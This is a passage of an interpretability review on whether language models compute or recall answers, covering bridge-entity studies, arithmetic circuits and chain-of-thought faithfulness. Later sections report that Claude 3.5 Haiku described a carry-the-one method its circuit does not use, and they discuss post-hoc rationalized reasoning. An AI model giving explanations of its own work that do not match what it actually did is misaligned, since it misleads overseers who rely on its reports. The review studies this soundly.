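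The Hubble models are closer to the usual situation, because they have up to 8 billion parameters and their planted benchmark answers are correct. Wei and colleagues found that training on the planted questions brought little or no improvement on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

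Researchers could use these pairs to calibrate the internal tests on recalled answers that are correct. They would pick questions that the model with planted answers gets right and its twin gets wrong, then compare them with unplanted questions that both get right. The first group should consist mostly of recalled answers, although the second could contain some too. The Hubble team designed the models to work with the logit lens, which would make this comparison easier. The calibration would still not cover written reasoning. Du and colleagues, whose models answered without writing any steps, also name that as a subject for future work.

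## Two-fact questions: looking for the missing middle step

A two-fact question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has a clear intermediate result to look for, namely Texas (the bridge entity). A model needs to represent Texas internally to compute the answer, but not to recall Austin through a stored link from Dallas.

Looking for a bridge entity avoids one problem with arithmetic, where a linear probe can subtract 4 from 7 by itself. A probe can't derive Texas from "Dallas" unless it was trained on Dallas. But Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many of a subject's properties at the end of its name, so a model may represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", even in a question about the city's population. Finding Texas inside the model therefore doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

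### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on few texts, and people can often name what those texts have in common. They then traced which features strengthened which others as the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

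The features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas. The word "capital" strengthened features that favour naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin". This described the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the real model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. That result doesn't show whether the model recalled "Austin" directly or computed it through Texas, since both routes start from Dallas.

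The more informative experiment replaced Texas with California inside the model while the prompt still said "Dallas". The researchers first ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A stored link between Dallas and Austin cannot produce Sacramento. The model must have a step that finds a state's capital, and the state's features must be able to control that step even when the prompt still says Dallas. Similarly, replacing the 3 with a 2 partway through (7 − 4) × 7 gives 14.

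The arithmetic version has one advantage, though. If the features from the Oakland sentence had represented Oakland as well as California, a stored link from Oakland to Sacramento would have given the same answer. The labels make this unlikely, because they are based on many texts in which the features are active. A stricter test would take the California features from a sentence about something other than Oakland, such as the state's governor.

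The swap also doesn't show how much the model relies on this step in normal use. Lindsey and colleagues say the model took a shortcut alongside the two steps even in this example. Suppressing Texas and adding California may have overpowered a stored link that usually contributes to "Austin". They had to inject replacements that were not US states more strongly than those that were. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. The Dallas example is good evidence that a model can compute an answer in this way, but it doesn't show how often models do.

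### Measuring the two steps over thousands of questions

A year earlier, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried to measure how often it happens. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types and gave them to three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

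For the first step, the score $R$ was the log probability that the logit lens, applied at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", gave to the first token of the bridge entity's name.

They checked whether this score was higher than for a similar prompt that doesn't refer to Stevie Wonder. In one comparison they changed the song to "Thriller", and in another they kept the song but changed the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second is the better control, because a model that represents Stevie Wonder whenever the song's title appears should score about the same on both prompts.

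For the second step, they nudged the activations in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \nabla_h R$$

They then checked whether a tiny nudge brought the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses the bridge entity to look up the mother, strengthening it should have this effect. The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer. Chance is 50%.

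| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. The smallest model passed both tests on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. The second test is also lenient, because it counts even a slight movement in the right direction. But Yang and colleagues looked for only one route, in one layer at a time, so they may have missed some computation.

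The results differ widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. With the 70B model, both tests succeeded in more than 64% of prompts for up to 12 of the 52 types. Questions about the national anthem of the country led by a particular president were among the most consistent across model sizes.

A model could answer some of these prompts by association. A follow-up by Yang and others, summarized in Pan and colleagues' survey, separated questions that invite such shortcuts from those that don't. Removing the shortcuts cut the models' performance by nearly a factor of three. Patchscopes, the method that has a model describe a vector in words, found the bridge entity where the models seemed to reason through both steps, but not where they seemed to use a shortcut.

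### Bridge entities that appear too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered out shortcuts by deleting parts of each question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. The first deletion detects popular guesses, and the second detects a simple association between the song and the answer. Neither detects an association between the whole phrase and the answer, which a model could learn from text that mentions all the facts together.

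They then compared questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the end of the song's title in 46% of the correct cases and in 46% of the failures. So whether John Lennon was readable there had no bearing on whether the model got to Yoko Ono. (Some of the 46% may come from Patchscopes itself, which can look up the performer of a song during its second run.)

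Timing seemed to matter more. The bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. For correct answers, Yoko Ono became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 13.5. Biran and colleagues suggest that when the bridge entity appears late, the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. The model may store "Lennon's spouse is Ono" in its early layers, which have already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

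The evidence for this is less clear in the other models. The bridge entity appeared later in failures in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them. It appeared slightly earlier in the other two.

To test the explanation, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same run, at the same position. This technique, called back-patching, gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. For between 32% and 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. This way of counting is generous, because a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a few of the patches might produce the right spouse by luck. A control would make the results more convincing, such as the share of failures in which back-patching produced some other specific wrong answer. Still,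 the explanation makes sense, and later experiments on small models support it.

### An answer that appears before the first bridge

If a model computes an answer in steps, the bridge entities should become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with questions from the MQuAKE benchmark that combine up to four facts. They used GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and kept the questions for which a model got both the full question and each individual fact right. With Patchscopes, they recorded the earliest layer at which they could read the first bridge entity at the end of the subject's name, and the earliest layer at which they could read the answer at the end of the question.

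| Facts in the question | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, first bridge | Llama 3, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-fact questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared at about layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at about layer 5.6, which the researchers call layer-order inversion. This would be a serious problem for the stepwise account, because the last position can only use what earlier positions held in earlier layers. If the answer really formed at layer 4, it could not have come from a bridge entity that formed at layer 5 or 6.

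In GPT-J, the answer came after the first bridge entity on average, for every length of question. Averages can hide individual questions in which the answer came first. Among the Llama 3 questions where both the answer and the first bridge entity were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-fact questions, 46% of three-fact questions and 70% of four-fact questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall broadly and then extract. In this account, the MLP blocks in shallow layers retrieve many things that the context makes likely, including entities several steps ahead, and attention in deeper layers picks out the one that answers the question. Recall spreads across positions as well as layers, so the words of the question can bring up the answer at the last position before the model has identified every bridge entity. In simplified form, the probability of the answer is

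$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{steps}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) \;+\; P(\text{direct})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct})$$

where $e_0$ is the subject, $e_i$ is the entity reached after step $i$, and $r_i$ is the relation the model looks up at that step. (Their full version adds a term for all other routes.) The product shrinks with every step. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, two steps succeed 64% of the time and four steps 41% of the time, so the direct route matters more in longer questions.

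In this report's terms, the first part of the formula is computation and the second is recall. The account is therefore close to the rival explanation that the early answer is a stored shortcut. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues treat the early answer as a hint that shifts the final choice while the steps continue, whereas a pure shortcut would make the steps unnecessary. Their layer measurements are consistent with both explanations.

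Their measurements also fit a duller explanation, which is noise. A vector from a shallow layer at the end of a question holds little content of its own, so Patchscopes may fill the gap with a common country or city that happens to be right. The procedure gives it many chances, because the researchers insert each vector at every layer of the second run and repeat this three times. With 32 layers, that makes 96 attempts. If each had an independent 1% chance of naming the answer by accident, the chance of at least one hit would be

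$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 0.62$$

and a single early hit is enough to set the recorded layer.

To account for this, the researchers repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. On three-fact questions in Llama 3, one version of this filter moved the answer from layer 4.64 to layer 7.44, so many of the earliest readings were probably accidents. On four-fact questions, the inversion remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.78 with that filter and 0.17 with the other. Counting how often Patchscopes outputs equally common wrong answers at the same layers would be a more direct check.

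Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early information affects the output. They ran the model with noise added to the subject, copied single activations from that run into a normal one, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Replacing shallow activations at the last few positions lowered the probability more than replacing those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3. The inversion in the averages therefore appeared in the model where those early activations had the least effect. Even in GPT-J, the result shows only that information about the subject reaches the end of the question early and affects the output. That information could be the subject's name rather than the answer.

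Because of layer-order inversion, there is good reason not to expect bridge entities and answers to appear in a neat sequence, but the inversion isn't yet good evidence that Llama 3 computed the answer before any intermediate result.

### Knowing every fact and failing to combine them

Much larger models often fail these questions when they have to answer immediately. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large open models, with written reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. To limit shortcuts, they removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in the chain, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. For the test of memory, they used only chains for which the model could recall every fact.

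| Source of the facts | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 37–64% | Not stated | At most 12% |
| The prompt | 100% | At least 94% | 81% (Kimi) |

In the prompt condition, the researchers gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains, so the models could not rely on memory. The models can evidently take two or three dependent steps in a single pass, but they have difficulty using the result of one lookup from memory to start another.

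Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't make every two-step task easy, though. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models almost always named a neighbour of a given point correctly, but named a point exactly two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. This task may be harder because it has no labelled relation to follow and the model must rule out direct neighbours.

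As questions required more facts, accuracy from memory fell faster than it would if each step failed independently at a constant rate. A two-fact question has one step where a lookup must use the result of an earlier one, and a four-fact question has three. If each of those steps succeeded independently 64% of the time, a model would get 0.64³, or about 26%, of the four-fact questions right, but no model got more than 12%. We would expect this drop if models run out of suitable layers.

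On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-fact questions for which it knew every fact, or 41%. Its success rate on three-fact questions was the same. The prompts differed from those given to DeepSeek and Kimi, but it seems more likely that many MQuAKE questions allow a shortcut or a good guess than that this small model is so much better at chaining facts. Shortcuts and guesses would also help explain answers that appear suspiciously early.

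Another way to limit shortcuts is to ask about combinations that nobody would write down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few documents can ever have connected the two. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-fact questions the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-fact questions every model was at or near chance. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt rejected responses that included any and notes a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.)

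These results are strong behavioural evidence that some models combine facts without writing out the steps, and that newer models had become much better at this by late 2025. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini on two-fact questions come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini's score was 46% instead of 60%, and Opus 4's was 17% instead of 31%. Text with no information about the problem can therefore make a correct answer more likely, apparently by giving the model more positions to work with. If removing a model's written reasoning lowers its accuracy, the model may have needed the extra positions rather than the steps written there.

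### Which facts a model can combine

Two studies from 2026 trained small models from scratch to find out why models fail to combine facts they know. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a workplace and a friend. Their models learned 97% of the single facts but scored about 1% on questions like "When was X's friend born?"

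The researchers then added combined facts about one group of people to the training data. Accuracy on two-fact questions about this group rose to as much as 76%, including for people left out of the final round of question training. For everyone else it stayed at chance in all nine formats tested. Naming the friend in the combined statements did not help by itself. Statements that left the friend out worked much better, as expected if the models were learning a direct link from X to the friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the training created associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. A correct answer from these models is therefore weak evidence of computation, even though nobody trained them on the exact question.

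Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found conditions in which a model did learn to combine facts. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 artificial facts, showing it 38,000 both alone and in pairs, and the other 2,000 only alone. After long training, the model answered new pairs drawn from the 38,000 perfectly. It also improved on new pairs whose first fact was one of the 2,000, but it never learned to answer pairs whose second fact was one of the 2,000.

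The new pairs were absent from the training data, so the model could not have memorized their answers. The researchers could read the bridge entity by layer 5, and they ran a stricter swap that the Dallas experiment lacked. They replaced the bridge entity's vector with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact. They also replaced the second relation's vector with one from a question with a different answer, so that the correct answer could not already be present there. These replacements usually broke the answer early in training but usually didn't later, and the improvement coincided with the model's success on new pairs. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, which allowed it to use the entity in new combinations.

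The bridge entity also formed correctly in the questions the model failed, but the upper layers could not look up the second fact from it. When the model learned a fact alone, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only passed it on, so the upper layers were not trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that both could do the same lookups. Accuracy on the pairs that had failed rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the second group, and to 84% when both did. This supports the explanation that Biran's team gave for larger models.

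The study also helps reconcile the other results. Karmim and colleagues linked the people in each group only to one another, so for anyone outside the trained group, the second fact had never served as a second step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. The natural fact had probably served as a second step many times in ordinary training text. No document outside the experiment contained the invented fact, so this success is hard to explain as a stored answer.

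### Evidence that would show a model computed Austin

Being able to read "Texas" inside the model is weak evidence that it computed the answer, because the bridge entity can be just as readable when a model fails. Showing that the answer depends on Texas is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. In the models that Du and colleagues trained, removing the bridge entity also weakened planted answers that the models had memorized. And if a model answers "Sacramento" when Texas is swapped for California, it can get from a state to its capital, but it may normally recall Austin directly.

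The case for computation is good when three findings occur together on the same question and the question leaves little room for a shortcut. First, Texas should be easier to detect inside the model than it is for a question about Dallas that doesn't need the state. Second, removing Texas while leaving Dallas intact should stop the model from answering Austin, and should do less harm to its recall of facts about Dallas that don't involve the state. Third, replacing Texas with other states, at about the model's normal strength, should produce their capitals. If the model still answers Austin after Texas is removed, a stored link or a backup route is enough to produce the answer, even if the replacement test works.

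The order in which Texas and Austin become readable is weaker evidence because it depends heavily on the reading method. Even a model that passed every test could have reached Austin before it wrote a word. A matching written explanation would then still be a post-hoc rationalization.

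## How models add numbers

Researchers knew which intermediate result to look for in the Dallas question, but for 36 + 59 the intermediate results depend on the method the model uses. A model with a table of whole sums would need none, while a model using the method taught in schools would add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The models that researchers have examined most closely seem instead to form several partial results, such as the rough size of the sum and its last digit, and combine them.

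Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2021 and 2024 that gave their answers immediately. Much less is known about how current models add.

### A bag of heuristics

The best-known account is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). It studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, but focused on Llama 3 8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token and so has to produce the whole answer in one pass.

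Activation patching shows that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5%, were enough to carry out most of the computation for any one operation.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One was active for subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and its output raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a remainder (for instance, when the first number was even), to a pattern of digits, or to two identical numbers. The researchers call these rules heuristics, and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

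Several rules together can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it has the highest score. The real model combines far more rules, and each adds only a little to an answer's score.

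An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons. Their ablations are better evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other questions.

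In a second test, the researchers switched off some of the neurons behind the rules that applied to a given question. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply, which is a stricter control than removing random parts of the model. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. A table of every sum up to 1,000 would need about 500,000 entries, but the researchers could explain most of Llama 3 8B's additions with 3,200 neurons. This difference alone doesn't rule out a table, since a network can spread many memories over the same neurons. But neurons that respond to whole ranges and remainders are hard to explain as parts of a table. The rules themselves are stored associations, which the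 model combines to compute an answer.

If OLMo-2 7B adds in a similar way, the weight edit that damaged its arithmetic may have deleted rules like these rather than whole sums.

The rules also explain how a model can get some sums wrong without having memorized the ones it gets right. Questions that Llama 3 8B answered incorrectly had slightly more matching neurons than those it answered correctly, but the neurons gave the right answer a smaller total boost. Such a model could solve a familiar problem and fail a version with new numbers just because the rules supported the new answer less strongly.

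Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They examined saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000 of its training, when it first became reasonably good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy, so the researchers found no sign of the switch from memorizing to computing that occurred in the small model trained on modular addition.

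### Numbers on circles

A rival account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers found that the vector for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top$$

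where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. Each cosine and sine together give a position on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 36 share a position because they have the same last digit. The first entry, $a$ itself, places the numbers along a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

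Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the modular addition model. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, after removing full turns | What the total says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

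The line separates 95 from 195, and the smaller circles help separate neighbouring numbers. Neighbours are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, which has period 100, so a slight error there would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model could add using only the line. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

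To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers patched in the vector the formula gives for $a$ instead of the real one. In GPT-J, the real vector raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, the helix version by up to 7.21, and a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions by up to 6.13. When the researchers fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, patching it in had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

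They then traced the process through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that adds the angles, but they suspect that GPT-J uses the standard trigonometric identities, as the modular addition model did. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happened in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. They think Llama probably uses other methods as well.

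More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, in which neurons with a period of 10 boost 85 and 105 along with 95. Forgotten carries seem an unlikely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

### Whether both accounts can hold

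The two accounts disagree about how organized the process is. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one interpretable algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues describe a collection of unrelated rules in which periodic patterns are only one part.

The same neuron can fit both descriptions, though. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a remainder rule and also detects one position on the circle with period 10. Both descriptions are harder to apply to range neurons. A neuron that depended only on the circle with period 100 and responded to answers from 150 to 180 would also respond to answers from 50 to 80. To respond only to the higher range, it would also have to depend on the line, or on something that the helix leaves out.

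The best evidence that both accounts can be true comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model added 6 to 8, the number for August, and converted the result, 14, into February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months.

To show this, they copied the part of the activations that carried the result into an ordinary addition question. The model output the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and never output a month. For questions about months the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the same test recovered the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had done the addition but failed to convert the result to a month.

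Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18. The neurons form groups, each of which is active at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and writes to the circle with the same period. When the model calculated four hours after 18:00, the outputs of the period-10 group added up to an arrow pointing at 2, the last digit of 22. The other groups did the same on their own circles.

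Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that block to zero reduced it only to 86%. Removing just the two neurons that track odd and even moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, as the trigonometric account predicts.

In this layer, the individual neurons look like heuristics, and the circles describe their combined output. Whether to call the result an algorithm is partly a matter of taste, and it makes little difference to the question of recall, because the model forms partial results either way. However, the study covers only one model. The researchers also had to make the signal ten times its normal size to steer the answer through the circles, so other parts of the activations probably carry information about the sum too.

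### Evidence from other formats and newer models

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared plain sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons badly damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons did little. This is evidence against the models storing answers separately for each format, because then different neurons should matter for "36 + 59" and for a word problem with the same numbers.

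Their most striking result is less informative, because the intervention may have copied over a finished answer without repairing the calculation. They took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But both runs used the same two numbers, and the copied activations included some from layers where a probe could already read the answer.

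The evidence on how newer models represent numbers is better than the evidence on how they add them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of every language model they examined, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They found the same patterns in how often numbers appear in ordinary text.

A periodic pattern is weak evidence that a model can use a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its vectors better than chance, because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied too much in other ways. The same kind of probe worked well on the transformer and on existing models with up to 671 billion parameters. Those models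 represent numbers in a way that suits addition on circles, but the study did not check whether they add that way.

### Two paths to 95

The Anthropic researchers who replaced Texas with California also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes "36+59=". They again worked with features rather than single neurons. The main paths run in parallel:

- **Size:** Features for numbers of roughly the right size feed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This supports a sum near 92.
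- **Last digit:** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into one for that particular pair. This supports a sum ending in 5.

The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the tens digit right without a separate carrying step. A path of intermediate precision also helps narrow down the size. If the size estimate were too far off, the answer would be wrong by 10, as most of GPT-J's wrong answers are.

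The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of single-digit sums. The researchers explain why the model needs such entries. Suppose a unit adds a contribution $u(a)$ from the first number to a contribution $v(b)$ from the second, and is active when the total is positive. To detect every sum equal to 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

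If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

The researchers tested the paths by setting features to the negative of their normal activation. When they did this to the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98. The size path was mostly intact, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Doing the same to the features for numbers ending in 9 produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The paths are evidently separable, but the exact wrong answers are harder to explain.

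Claude 3.5 Haiku thus recalls that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and computes 95 by combining that digit with an estimate of the sum's size. This resembles using the digit table in the first section, except that the model estimates instead of adding the tens column.

### The same lookup in a list of references

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no sums. In one table of astronomical observations, each measurement lasted about 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a measurement had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict its end time, minute 45.

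The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in academic references. One reference cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which started in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This counts as reuse because the same feature does the same job in different contexts. A stored link between that reference and 1995 could not produce 1998, just as a link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento. The model may have such links for well-known references, but it also has a lookup that works on years, minutes and plain sums. Searching the training data for "36 + 59 = 95" would miss most of the text in which this lookup is useful.

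The lookup features can also supply an intermediate result. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 favour 9 as an output by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into the steps that lead to 27. A model would need this kind of route to compute (7 − 4) × 7, although the evidence here is a traced graph, not an experiment that replaced the 9 with another number.

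### The model's explanation of its method

The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. The model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. When they traced how the model calculated the sum in this longer prompt, they found the same kinds of features as before, including those for estimating the sum's size and looking up its last digit.

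The model's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced circuit contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The tracing method is incomplete and could have missed a carrying step, but the model could add the numbers without one. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, and nothing in that process required its explanations to match its circuits.

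The false explanation does not show that the model recalled 95. In people, being able to do something and being able to explain it usually go together, so a teacher might reasonably suspect copying if a student gave the right answer but misdescribed the method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that inferences like this are unreliable for language models. A language model contains many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and the ones that produce an explanation need not be the ones that produced the answer.

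The model could have given the same description after looking up 95 in a table, so the description doesn't show whether it computed or recalled the answer. The evidence that it computed the answer comes from the circuit and the interventions. Even an accurate description of the two paths would have been post-hoc, because the model had already output 95. If it had written out the school method first, it could have used the written 15 and the carried 1 to reach its answer, and the same explanation might have been true.

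## Answers that can be read before the written reasoning begins

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 only after it had output 95, so the explanation cannot have produced the answer. When a model writes its reasoning first, the order of the text is less useful for telling whether the reasoning produced the answer, because the model may already have an answer before it starts writing. Researchers can predict a model's final answer almost perfectly from its activations before it writes any reasoning on some yes-or-no questions, but they mostly can't do this on multistep arithmetic.

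### What post-hoc rationalization requires

A model can form an answer before it writes any reasoning and still depend on that reasoning for its final answer, so an early answer does not by itself make the reasoning a rationalization. Given (7 − 4) × 7, for example, a model could form 21 silently, write out 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, and then take its final answer from the last line. If somebody changed the written 3 to a 2, this model would answer 14, even though it had already formed 21.

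A model's written reasoning is a post-hoc rationalization only if the model has an answer before it starts writing, that early answer causes the final one, and the written steps do not. Each condition needs its own test, and each test has a weakness.

| Condition | Test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an answer before it starts writing | Probe the activations at the end of the prompt | The probe may combine facts that the model has not yet combined |
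| The early answer causes the final one | Change the early answer inside the model | The change may also alter the steps, or act directly on the final words |
| The written steps do not cause the final answer | Remove the steps or put mistakes in them | Without the steps, the model may find the answer in another way |

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known tests of the written steps in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is already certain, and add that such reasoning can still accurately describe how the model reached that conclusion.

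They gave a chat model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of reasoning per question. They then cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer after the first of five sentences matched the answer after all five, the last four had probably not changed it.

They plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, against how much of the reasoning they had kept. The area above this curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows as more of the reasoning is needed to get the same answer.

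| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area above the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
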